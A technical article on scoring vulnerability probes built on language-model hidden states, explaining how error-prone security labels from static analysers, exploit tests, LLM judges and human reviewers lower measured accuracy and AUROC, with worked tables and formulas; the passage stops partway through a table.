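# Estimating how well a vulnerability probe works when the security labels are unreliable

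## Vulnerability probes and the labels they are scored against

A vulnerability probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a piece of code is insecure from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing it. Researchers build probes because language models now write a great deal of software, human security review is slow, and running a probe takes little more computation than one pass of the model over the text. They evaluate a probe by comparing its predictions with security labels. The labeller that produces these labels may be a static analyser, an exploit test, a second language model or a person. A static analyser, such as CodeQL, Semgrep or Bandit, searches code for insecure patterns without running it. An exploit test is a program that attacks the code and records whether the attack works. All of these labellers make mistakes, so a published accuracy of 80%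 measures agreement with a fallible labeller, and the probe's real accuracy may be higher or lower.

### Hidden states and the probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position has a list of numbers, called its hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. In Llama3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the hidden state at layer 15 has 4,096 numbers, according to *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026). A researcher can collect hidden states without having the model write anything, because one forward pass over a finished text gives them at every layer (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?*, 2025).

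Take a made-up Python function that looks up a user:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

and a safe version of it:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

Suppose `name` comes from a form on a web page. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` into the form changes the meaning of the first query, and the database returns every user. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software weakness. In the second version, the database treats the input as a plain value, so it searches for a user with that name and finds none.

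To train a linear probe, a researcher runs many such pairs through the model and keeps one hidden state *s* for each function, usually the one at the last token of a chosen layer. Each *s* gets a label *y*, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for secure. The probe is a list of weights *w*, as long as *s*, plus a single number *b*, and its score is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·s + b))),

a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b*, and leaves the language model alone, so as to make the cross-entropy loss −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] small on average. If the probe gives the unsafe `find_user` a score of 0.9, the loss on that item is about 0.11; at a score of 0.2 it is about 1.61. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, used this recipe in an equivalent form with two outputs. They had only about 50 to 150 training items for each type of weakness,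 trained a probe at every layer, and kept the layer with the lowest loss.

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, argue for a simple classifier because a more complex one could combine weak, scattered signals into an answer, or memorise the labels. A high score would then reflect the classifier's own work more than the content of the hidden states. This matters less to people who want a working detector. The probe that Lbath and Amini (2026) trained in *REVA*, for example, has 0.57 million parameters, takes the hidden states of all the function's tokens at four layers, and learns which tokens to weight most heavily. Weighting tokens this way makes sense if a flaw often sits in a few of them, such as a call to `gets` where the programmer should have used `fgets`.

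### One program through the pipeline

Suppose a researcher gives a coding model the prompt "Write a Python function that looks up a user by name", and the model returns the unsafe version above. The code then needs a label. A static analyser would flag it under a rule against building SQL by joining strings. An exploit test would set up a small database, pass in the malicious name and check whether the function returns rows it should not. Either way, the program is labelled "vulnerable". Separately, the researcher feeds the hidden state into the probe, which outputs, say, 0.83. With a cut-off of 0.5, this counts as a prediction of "vulnerable". The prediction matches the label, so the researcher records a success. The reported accuracy is the share of successes over a few thousand programs.

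Studies differ in where they take the hidden state from. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, took it at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and asked whether the coming program would be secure. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, used a second, open-weight model as a reviewer of finished code, because the most widely used coding agents do not expose their internals. (That study tested on functions from disclosed vulnerabilities and left code written by agents to future work.)

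Labelling is much harder for model-written code than for the older datasets in this field, which take their labels from commit history. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual strategy, in which a researcher finds a commit that fixed a known vulnerability and treats the code as vulnerable before the fix and secure after it. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset with stricter rules. A function counts as vulnerable if it is the only one the security fix changed, or if the vulnerability's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database points to it. The repaired version and every unchanged function in the same commit count as benign. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions, so about 3% are vulnerable (our arithmetic).

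Such labels also have faults. A fix may include unrelated cleanup, and the functions it leaves untouched are "only assumed safe" (*Beyond the Diff*, 2026). *VulValidate* (2026) compared three datasets and found that 10.49% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appeared with a non-vulnerable label. Still, these labels are based on flaws that people found and repaired.

A program that a model has just written has no history of attacks, reports or patches from which to label it. A security test could supply the label, but Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPLASH* that someone who already knows the vulnerability has to write that test for each task. Researchers can either keep to benchmark tasks for which experts have written tests or label every program with a method that doesn't need them. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) took the first option in *SecReason*, using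 six open models and two benchmarks. They called a program insecure if it passed its functional tests but failed at least one security test. The insecure share of working programs ranged from 13.2% to 61.3%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks generated code both by running exploits and with the static analysers CodeQL and Joern. Its benchmark, CASE-Bench, has 145 tasks built from publicly recorded vulnerabilities, each with functional tests and a working exploit. The two methods gave different verdicts on 36.8% of the 28,984 working programs. They do not measure quite the same thing, so a disagreement does not necessarily mean that either verdict is wrong.

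### Three questions behind one label

"Vulnerable" can mean that the code contains one particular weakness, that it contains any weakness, or that an attacker could exploit it in the program where it runs.

Benchmarks with security tests mostly check for one particular weakness. CWEval, the benchmark that Sternfeld and colleagues used, gives each task a test for one target CWE, and a program that passes it may have other flaws. Broad scans come closer to checking for any weakness, though they can find only weaknesses that their rules describe. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran Semgrep's security rules over every function in its dataset and mapped each finding to its CWE.

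Exploitability depends on things outside the code being judged. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, give the example of a TensorFlow Lite function that divides by an argument called `num_splits` and crashes if a caller passes zero. Nobody can tell from the function alone whether a caller can pass zero, since every caller might check the value first. They examined functions from the most popular vulnerability datasets and found that for more than 90%, nobody could tell whether the function was vulnerable or secure without seeing the calling context. This was true of functions with either label. It is a serious problem for any probe that gets one function at a time, because when the probe's output differs from such a label, the cause may be missing information rather than a weak probe.

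Three variants of `find_user` show how the answers come apart:

| Variant | SQL injection? | Any weakness? | Exploitable in context? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joined string; `name` comes from a web form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joined string; callers only ever pass three fixed names | Yes | Yes | No |
| Placeholder query; database password written into the code | No | Yes | Depends on who can get the code and reach the database |

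A static analyser that flags the second variant correctly identifies the weakness but wrongly implies that it is dangerous. An exploit test may make the same mistake if it calls the function directly instead of through its real callers, which is why *VulValidate* calls for tests that preserve the guards and calling conditions of the original program. An injection attack fails on the third variant, and the resulting label "secure" is correct for SQL injection but wrong for weaknesses in general. Yu and colleagues state explicitly in their CASE-Bench definitions that a failed exploit does not rule out other vulnerabilities.

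Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a program would be "functional and secure", so their labels put a program that does not work in the same class as one that works but leaks data. A probe could do well on these labels partly by recognising prompts for which the model will write broken code. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by setting non-working programs aside first.

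"True label" here means whether the code contains the weakness under a stated definition, and a labeller is wrong only relative to that definition.

### The measures, on 100 programs

Suppose a team of experts has established which of 100 programs are vulnerable, and a labeller has judged the same programs. The numbers are invented.

| | Truly vulnerable | Truly secure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
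| Labeller flags | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Labeller passes | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of vulnerable programs that the labeller flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of secure programs that it passes, 70 of 80, or 87.5%. Both are calculated down a column of the table, among programs with the same true status. Someone who has only the label usually wants to know how likely it is to be correct. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged programs that are truly vulnerable, 15 of 25, or 60%, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of passed programs that are truly secure, 70 of 75, or about 93%.

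PPV and NPV depend on the share of programs that are vulnerable, even when the labeller's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. On a set that is half vulnerable, this labeller's PPV would rise to about 86% and its NPV would fall to about 78%. An error rate measured on one dataset may therefore not apply to another.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 85 of 100. It can make a labeller look better than it is. A labeller that passed every program would be right on 80 of these 100 but would find no vulnerabilities.

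AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off, and that trick does not improve it. It is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen secure one, with ties counted as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If a flag is a score of 1 and a pass is a score of 0, the vulnerable program scores higher in 15 × 70 = 1,050 pairs and ties in 500, so the AUROC is (1,050 + 250) / 1,600, or about 0.81. A probe's scores are graded, so ties are rare, but the calculation is the same.

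AUROC can differ widely from the win rate within matched pairs, which compares each vulnerable function only with its own repaired version, though the two are easy to confuse. Melo and colleagues found that the vulnerable function lay further along their learned direction in 87–88% of pairs, while the AUROC for telling vulnerable from secure functions individually peaked at 0.648.

Two numbers summarise a labeller by combining these quantities. Youden's J is sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.625, and it is zero for a labeller no better than chance. The attenuation factor is PPV + NPV − 1, here about 0.53. When the labeller's errors are unrelated to the probe's score, they multiply the distance between the probe's AUROC and 0.5 by this factor.

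These definitions apply equally well to a probe, with its verdicts replacing the labeller's in the rows. The columns should still hold the true labels, but nobody has those in a real evaluation, so the researcher uses the labeller's verdicts instead. Scored this way against the labeller above, a flawless probe would have an accuracy of 85%. A probe that reproduced all of the labeller's verdicts, including the mistakes, would have an accuracy of 100%, even though it would be right about only 85 programs.

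### Kinds of label error

Labels can be wrong in the training data, the test data, or both. Wrong training labels change *w* and *b* and may produce a worse probe, but correct test labels still give an accurate measure of its performance. Wrong test labels make the score inaccurate without changing the probe. This second problem is more troublesome for anyone reading a published score, because improving the probe doesn't fix it. The two problems often occur together, since the simplest procedure is to run one labeller over all the programs and then split them into a training set and a test set.

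Label errors are easiest to handle when they depend only on the true class. Every vulnerable program then has the same 25% chance of being labelled secure, whether its flaw is an injection or a missing permission check, and every secure program has the same 12.5% chance of being labelled vulnerable. Sensitivity and specificity describe such errors completely, and within each class the errors are independent of the probe's score.

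Real labellers seldom behave like this. Rahman and colleagues note that static analysers are good at flagging dangerous code that is present, such as SQL built by string formatting, but often miss flaws where something is missing, such as input validation or the random salt in a password hash. The analyser in the table might have reached 75% sensitivity by flagging all ten SQL queries built by string formatting and five of ten missing checks. On a test set containing only missing checks, its sensitivity would be 50%.

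Labelling errors that depend on the code can also distort a probe's score in a new way, depending on the probe. If the probe handles injections and missing checks equally well, the analyser's misses are still unrelated to the probe's scores. If the probe is also poor at detecting missing checks, it and the analyser make errors on the same programs, and the evaluation counts every joint miss as a correct "secure". Training a probe on the labeller's output makes these shared errors more likely. For example, suppose a version of `find_user` harmlessly joins a query to a constant table name defined in the same file, and the analyser flags it. A probe trained on the analyser's labels has learnt that joined strings near a database call mean "vulnerable", so it flags the function too, and the evaluation counts a success. Classifiers do learn surface cues like this. Risse and colleagues got results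 comparable to those of leading vulnerability detectors from a simple model that used only word counts.

Label errors unrelated to the probe's score pull a better-than-chance AUROC down towards 0.5, whereas errors that the labels share with the probe can push the measured AUROC above the true one. Labellers can also share errors with each other. Two static analysers with rules for similar patterns will both pass a function whose only flaw is a missing check, so their agreement is poor evidence that the function is secure.

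## How often security labels on model-written code are wrong

The labeller in the 100-program example had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 87.5%. Real static analysers mostly do worse on model-written code, and their error rates vary so much between sets of programs that a researcher cannot safely reuse figures from another study. Exploit tests are more reliable when they succeed than when they fail. The reliability of people and language-model judges depends heavily on the question they are asked.

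### Static analysis against exploits

The largest comparison comes from A.S.E 2.0, which has 145 tasks drawn from 51 open-source projects. Yu and colleagues made each task by removing the code that a security fix had changed, typically about ten lines. Six models filled in the missing code from a description that named no attack or defence. Each model attempted every task three times under each of 19 ways of choosing what other code it was given. This produced 49,590 programs, of which 28,984 passed the functional tests.

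The researchers then gave each working program two verdicts. For the first, they attacked the program in a container and looked for an observable effect, such as a memory error or an action the attacker had no right to take. For the second, they ran CodeQL and Joern queries specific to the weakness in question and counted an alarm only if its path crossed the newly written code, which is a more careful use of static analysis than a default scan.

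| | Exploit succeeded | Exploit failed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysers flag | 13,167 | 1,901 | 15,068 |
| Analysers pass | 8,778 | 5,138 | 13,916 |
| Total | 21,945 | 7,039 | 28,984 |

If we treat the exploit verdict as the true label for now, the analysers' sensitivity is 0.60 (13,167 / 21,945) and their specificity is 0.73 (5,138 / 7,039). Their PPV is 0.87 (13,167 / 15,068), and their NPV, which we calculated ourselves, is 0.37 (5,138 / 13,916). The two verdicts agree on 18,305 programs, or 63.2%.

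The NPV is more worrying than the PPV, because the exploit succeeded against 63% of the programs that the analysers passed. If a researcher used these verdicts as labels, most programs in the "secure" class would be exploitable. Much of this is due to the base rate, since the exploit succeeded against 76% of all the working programs. The base rate also makes the PPV look more impressive than it is, since the exploit's success rate is only 11 percentage points higher among flagged programs, at 87%. Labelling every program vulnerable would match the exploit results 76% of the time, which is more often than the analysers did (our arithmetic).

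The same queries did much better on historical code whose status the researchers already knew. They missed 17% of the original vulnerable versions (a sensitivity of 0.83) and flagged 13% of the patched ones. Anyone who had calibrated the analysers on this historical code would have badly overestimated how well they worked on the generated code. One likely reason for the gap is that models often write incorrect checks. Yu and colleagues give off-by-one bounds checks as an example of what the analysers missed, and they warn that a static-only evaluation favours code that merely contains defensive patterns.

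The error rates are also less precise than they look from the size of the table. The 28,984 programs are about 200 attempts at each of 145 tasks, and 67 of those tasks come from just six projects. A different choice of vulnerabilities could change the error rates noticeably.

### Errors in the exploit verdict

A successful attack is strong evidence that the weakness exists. To see how often programs that resist an attack still have the weakness, Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the exploit for each of 40 tasks, for example by encoding the malicious input differently. The variants succeeded against 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original exploit.

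A manual audit agreed with the exploit verdict on 95.7% of generations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa between the static and exploit verdicts was only 0.25. The researchers had also tested every exploit on the original code, where it had to succeed on the vulnerable version and fail on the patched one.

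If the 7.3% rate of missed attacks held for all 7,039 programs that resisted the exploit, about 514 of them would actually be exploitable. The analysers' sensitivity would be 0.61 and their specificity 0.79 if they had flagged all 514, or 0.59 and 0.71 if they had passed them all (our arithmetic). The sensitivity of 0.60 therefore changes little, but the specificity is less certain. It could be even less certain than this range suggests, because three variants do not cover every possible attack, and some of the 1,901 programs that were flagged but not broken may contain a flaw that none of the exploits triggers.

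### Static analysers against reviewers and tests

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation and Vulnerability Detection*, compared static analysers with human reviewers. GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each of 108 Python tasks, using a prompt that makes the model criticise and revise its own code. Each task was designed to elicit one CWE. One reviewer judged all 1,080 programs for the target CWE. A second independently judged one program per task, and the two agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94. The first reviewer alone labelled the other 972 programs, under the oversight of a faculty expert.

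By these labels, 39% of the programs were vulnerable. CodeQL flagged 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 67% of its flags were correct. Semgrep flagged 54% of them, and 52% of its flags were correct. From these figures we calculate a specificity of about 0.89 for CodeQL and 0.68 for Semgrep, so Semgrep found more vulnerable programs largely by flagging more programs of both kinds. Semgrep also passed 60% of the programs, almost the same as the 61% that the reviewers judged secure. But it missed 46% of the vulnerable programs and flagged about 32% of the secure ones, so a matching total is weak evidence that a labeller is accurate.

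Firouzi and Ghafari state that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts matched the reviewers' labels, but this figure needs correcting because the recall and precision they report imply about 68%. CodeQL flagged about 143 of roughly 421 vulnerable programs. At a precision of 0.67, it also flagged about 70 of the 659 secure programs and correctly passed about 589. That makes about 732 correct verdicts out of 1,080 (our arithmetic). The difference matters because a labeller that passed every program would score 61%, so the stated figure would make CodeQL no more accurate than that. The gap is smaller for Semgrep, where they state 65% and their table implies about 63%.

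In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) show how strongly such results depend on the choice of programs. They ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs that three models wrote for three Python benchmarks.

On SecEvalPlus, 62.0% to 87.3% of the working programs failed at least one of the benchmark's security tests, depending on the model. The analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those insecure programs. On RiskyPy they flagged 80.0% to 93.8% of the insecure programs, but that benchmark includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a trial solution. The analysers also flagged most of RiskyPy's secure programs, including 99 of the 115 programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash that the benchmark's judge labelled secure (our arithmetic).

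In the third benchmark, BaxBench, evaluators attack running web backends. Of DeepSeek's flagged applications, 38.6% were exploitable, compared with 41.0% of all its working applications, so flagged applications were no more likely to be exploitable. Across the benchmarks, the same two tools' sensitivity ranged from 4% to 94%, with the highest values on tasks selected to trigger the tools.

*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) looked only at code that analysers had passed. Bandit and Semgrep found nothing in 654 of 1,355 Python files from three security datasets. One agent searched those 654 files for weaknesses, and a second wrote exploits and ran them in containers. Both agents were built on the model gpt-5.4-nano. The second agent confirmed a weakness in 83 files (12.7% of the 654), or 95 if partial successes count.

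This figure is hard to compare with the 63% in A.S.E 2.0. The second agent tested only files that the first had marked as suspicious, so it will have missed some exploitable ones. But a model that checks its own suspicions may also confirm too many of them. It confirmed all 29 candidates in two categories of weak random numbers, where the demonstration may only show that a generator is not cryptographically secure. Of the 120 confirmed weaknesses, 106 came from RedCode, a dataset of deliberately risky scenarios, and 12 came from CyberNative, the dataset of model-written vulnerable code. The study is good evidence that code can be exploitable even when a scanner finds nothing, but it tells us little about how often this happens in ordinary model-written code.

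### Language-model judges and human reviewers

Language-model judges can err in the opposite direction from static analysers. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) manually checked a sample of programs from a Mistral model trained with SVEN, a method for making models write safer code. They compared their verdicts with those of three static analysers (CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer) and two language models (Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3.3-70B). They give the sample size as 44, but the counts for each labeller add up to 42, of which 21 were vulnerable.

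CodeQL flagged two of the vulnerable programs and none of the secure ones. Llama flagged all 42 programs, so its verdicts did not distinguish vulnerable code from secure code. Qwen flagged 20 of the vulnerable programs and 18 of the secure ones, and in one case reported that sensitive data leaked through logging in code that did no logging. Each of the five labellers agreed with the manual verdict on 50% to 57% of the programs (our arithmetic), which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The sample is very small and both judges are old models, so these rates are not a reliable guide to current models.

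More recently, Lunghi and colleagues used gpt-5.1 with medium reasoning effort as the security judge for RiskyPy, because they needed one that was independent of the analysers. Two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, labelled 50 programs using the same definition as the judge. The judge's labels matched one engineer's on 74% of the programs and the other's on 72%, but the engineers agreed with each other on only 66% (kappa 0.36).

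The judge matched the engineers' label on 84.9% of the 33 programs where the engineers agreed. These are probably the easier programs, and with so few of them the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 93% (our arithmetic). The result is encouraging compared with the older judges, but it does not give the judge's sensitivity and specificity, because the other 17 programs have no settled label.

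The two engineers agreed much less than the reviewers in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, whose kappa was 0.94, probably because they were asked a broader question. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named CWE, whereas the two engineers had to decide whether a program contained any vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task. One engineer called 30 programs secure and the other called 17 secure, and the first was more lenient in 15 of their 17 disagreements. They seem to have had different thresholds for calling something a vulnerability. A narrower definition might remove that difference, but choosing more experienced reviewers would not.

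The table lists the measured rates. The rows for Lunghi and colleagues cover the programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, with three runs pooled. We calculated the specificities for Lunghi and colleagues and for Firouzi and Ghafari ourselves, as well as all the rates for Dai and colleagues.

| Labeller | Programs | Reference label | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL and Joern | 28,984 working programs (Yu and colleagues) | Exploit | 0.60 | 0.73 |
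| CodeQL and Joern | Original vulnerable and patched code (Yu and colleagues) | Known status | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| CodeQL | 1,080 GPT-4o programs (Firouzi and Ghafari) | Reviewers, target CWE | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Semgrep | The same 1,080 | Reviewers, target CWE | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Semgrep or Bandit | SecEvalPlus, 347 programs (Lunghi and colleagues) | Security tests | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Semgrep or Bandit | BaxBench, 166 programs (Lunghi and colleagues) | Exploits | 0.32 | 0.64 |
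| Semgrep or Bandit | RiskyPy, 211 programs (Lunghi and colleagues) | gpt-5.1 judge | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| CodeQL | 42 programs (Dai and colleagues) | Manual check | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Bearer | The same 42 | Manual check | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Bandit | The same 42 | Manual check | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | The same 42 | Manual check | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Llama3.3-70B as judge | The same 42 | Manual check | 1.00 | 0.00 |

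On model-written code, no labeller in the table scores above 0.33 on Youden's J, and most score below 0.15. The reference labels contain errors too, especially the gpt-5.1 verdicts on RiskyPy, so the individual values are approximate.

### Where the errors come from

The simplest cause of error is a missing rule. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 Python prompts to seven coding tools and searched the resulting 567 programs for 12 CWEs. CodeQL found no instances of six of these CWEs, three of which had no query. When the researchers used GPT-4o to check for those six instead, it reported 436 findings (our arithmetic), including 51 SQL injections. Some may be false alarms, given how other judges have behaved, but it is hard to believe that all are. Pourleyli and colleagues found a similar gap in Bandit and Semgrep. Neither tool reported a weak password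 hash (CWE-916) in the 1,355 files, but the exploit agent confirmed nine.

An analyser's rule can also be too narrow to catch a flaw. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a program that is meant to redirect users only to pages on `example.com`. It checks the address against a pattern that `https://example.com@evil.com` may match, although a browser would take the user to `evil.com`. The analysers did not flag the code, and GPT-4o often offered it as secure.

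Many false alarms happen because a rule checks the form of the code without following the data. For example, a rule against joined SQL strings flags the `find_user` whose callers pass only fixed names. CodeQL avoids some of these alarms because it can trace data from an untrusted source to a dangerous call. But if it is run on `find_user` without the web page that calls it, it may find no recognised source to trace from and so report nothing. This probably helps explain why CodeQL had few false alarms but many misses in both studies that checked its results by hand.

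Even an analyser that tracks data flow may lack the context it needs. BaxBench requires every server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0 so that the tests can reach it, and one Semgrep rule flags that setting. This was the most frequent alert on the benchmark, and in context it was always false. Missing context can make human labels unreliable too. Dai and colleagues say CodeQL missed a vulnerability in a program that runs a shell script supplied by its caller, but the task was to run a supplied backup script. Whether that is command injection depends on who can choose the script, which can't be determined from the function alone.

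Exploit tests can also produce wrong labels, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to security. Lunghi and colleagues tried a repair method called FDSP, which passes Bandit's reports back to the model and asks for fixes. On BaxBench, the share of DeepSeek's applications that the exploits broke fell from 32.1% to zero. But FDSP had changed the address the servers listened on, and only 2.4% of the applications still worked. An evaluator who counted every failed attack as "secure" would have labeled all the applications secure. A.S.E 2.0 avoids this error by requiring a program to pass its functional tests first.

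Finally, a label that covers only a task's target CWE can miss common flaws. In the programs that Morkonda and colleagues scanned, the most common finding was exposure of sensitive information (381 instances), mostly from prompts aimed at another CWE. In 69% of these instances, the program started a Flask web application in debug mode, which can let an attacker run code on the server. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers also checked only the target CWE. Both analysers often reported weaknesses outside it, and nobody judged whether those reports were right. If the comparison counted those reports as flags, some of the apparent false alarms were real flaws.

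### Datasets from commit history

Researchers first studied label errors in datasets built from commits. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) estimated that 20% to 71% of the vulnerability labels in the real-world datasets it examined were inaccurate. A year later, PrimeVul used stricter rules to try to reduce such errors. The PrimeVul paper reports 94% label accuracy for SVEN's small, hand-vetted dataset, which shows that careful curation can produce good labels. However, that curation relied on security fixes, which new model-written code lacks.

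## How label errors lower measured accuracy and AUROC

Suppose a researcher tests a probe on the 28,984 working programs in A.S.E 2.0 and uses labels from the static analysers, which had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.73 when checked against the exploits. A probe that correctly classifies 80% of the programs in each class would have a measured accuracy of 57.9%, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.57. Even a perfect probe would have a measured accuracy of only 63.2% and a measured AUROC of only 0.62.

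These figures come from two formulas that assume independent errors, meaning that among programs with the same true status, the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores. For the cross-table from Yu and colleagues, for example, the probe must give the same distribution of scores to the exploitable programs that the analysers flagged and to those they missed. Real labellers often violate this assumption, but all the calculations below make it and treat the exploit verdict as the true label. We calculated the figures derived from the cross-table ourselves.

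### The accuracy formula

A probe's verdict matches a label when both are right or both are wrong. For the 80% probe, the four cells of the cross-table contribute as follows:

| Programs | Number | The probe matches the label if it is | Expected matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitable, flagged | 13,167 | right | 10,534 |
| Exploitable, passed | 8,778 | wrong | 1,756 |
| Resisted the exploit, passed | 5,138 | right | 4,110 |
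| Resisted the exploit, flagged | 1,901 | wrong | 380 |

The probe matches the analysers' labels on 16,780 programs in total, or 57.9%. In 2,136 of these, the probe and the analysers made the same mistake by chance. Another 8,543 programs that the probe classified correctly are counted as errors because the analysers mislabelled them.

To write this in general, let *v* be the share of programs that are truly vulnerable, *s* and *c* the probe's sensitivity and specificity, and Se and Sp the labeller's. Then

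observed accuracy = v[s·Se + (1 − s)(1 − Se)] + (1 − v)[c·Sp + (1 − c)(1 − Sp)].

If the probe has the same accuracy *a* in both classes, this reduces to

observed accuracy = a·g + (1 − a)(1 − g),

where g = v·Se + (1 − v)·Sp is the share of labels that are correct, here 0.632. The short version also holds when the labeller is equally accurate in both classes, whatever the probe is like.

The same expression can be written as 0.5 + (2g − 1)(a − 0.5). With these labels, 2g − 1 is 0.263, so four points of true accuracy add about one point to the measured accuracy. At g = 0.5, every probe of this kind would have a measured accuracy of 50%.

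When fewer than half of the labels are correct, as can happen with real tools, better probes get lower scores. On SecEvalPlus, Semgrep and Bandit missed so many insecure programs that their labels were wrong for at least 58% of each model's working programs. A perfect probe scored against those labels would have a measured accuracy of at most 42% (our arithmetic).

### The AUROC law

With noisy labels, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flagged program gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen passed one. The flagged program is truly vulnerable with probability PPV, and the passed program is truly secure with probability NPV. In the cross-table these are 0.874 and 0.369. There are four kinds of pair, and *A* stands for the probe's true AUROC:

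| Flagged program | Passed program | Share of pairs | Chance that the flagged program scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable | Secure | PPV × NPV = 0.323 | A |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | PPV × (1 − NPV) = 0.551 | 0.5 |
| Secure | Secure | (1 − PPV) × NPV = 0.047 | 0.5 |
| Secure | Vulnerable | (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV) = 0.080 | 1 − A |

The two values of 0.5 come from assuming that the analysers' mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores. Under that assumption, when both programs in a pair are truly vulnerable, neither is more likely to score higher. These pairs lower the measured AUROC the most here, because they make up over half of the comparisons.

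Multiplying each share by its chance and adding up the four rows gives

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (PPV + NPV − 1)(A − 0.5).

The attenuation factor PPV + NPV − 1 is 0.243. A perfect probe would therefore score 0.5 + 0.243 × 0.5 = 0.62, and a probe with a true score of 0.80 would score 0.5 + 0.243 × 0.3 = 0.57. A reader who saw 0.57 without knowing that the labels were unreliable would probably conclude that the hidden states contain almost no information about security.

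The law comes from *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015). Their version is (1 − α − β)A + (α + β)/2, where α is 1 − PPV and β is 1 − NPV, which is the same equation rearranged. They first prove it for the balanced error rate, the unweighted average of the error rates in the two classes, and then extend it to AUROC by writing AUROC as an average of balanced error over many cut-offs. The proof by kinds of pair follows *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

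Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) derive the same four-term sum in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, for scores meant to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. (Their "TPR" is called PPV here.) In their formula, independent errors pull every AUROC value towards 0.5, so their main text is misleading when it calls AUROC under such errors "noisy but *unbiased*". Independent errors do preserve the expected ranking of the methods. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) states more clearly that random label errors bias AUROC too.

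*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) gives an approximation for a balanced test set with a small number of random label errors. If *e* of *N* labels are wrong, the expected shift in AUROC is about (e/N) × |2A − 1|, where *A* is the true AUROC. With 5% of labels wrong, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 loses about 0.03 and one with 0.60 loses about 0.01 (our arithmetic), so label errors lower the scores of good probes more. This is an average over random errors. According to the same analysis, the worst possible placement of the errors can seriously lower any probe's score.

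### The effect of the vulnerability rate

Because PPV and NPV depend on the vulnerability rate, the attenuation factor does too. Let *f* be the share of programs that the labeller flags, which is v·Se + (1 − v)(1 − Sp). Then PPV is v·Se/f, and the share of passed programs that are vulnerable, 1 − NPV, is v(1 − Se)/(1 − f). Subtracting the second from the first gives v(Se − f)/(f(1 − f)). Since Se − f equals (1 − v)J, where J is Youden's J, the result is

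PPV + NPV − 1 = J × v(1 − v) / (f(1 − f)).

In the running example, J is 0.330, v(1 − v) is 0.184 and f(1 − f) is 0.250, which again gives 0.243.

The table keeps the analysers' sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only the vulnerability rate.

| Truly vulnerable | Flagged | Accuracy shown by a perfect probe | Attenuation factor | AUROC shown by a perfect probe | AUROC shown by a true 0.80 |
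| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 28% | 72.6% | 0.048 | 0.524 | 0.514 |
| 10% | 30% | 71.7% | 0.141 | 0.570 | 0.542 |
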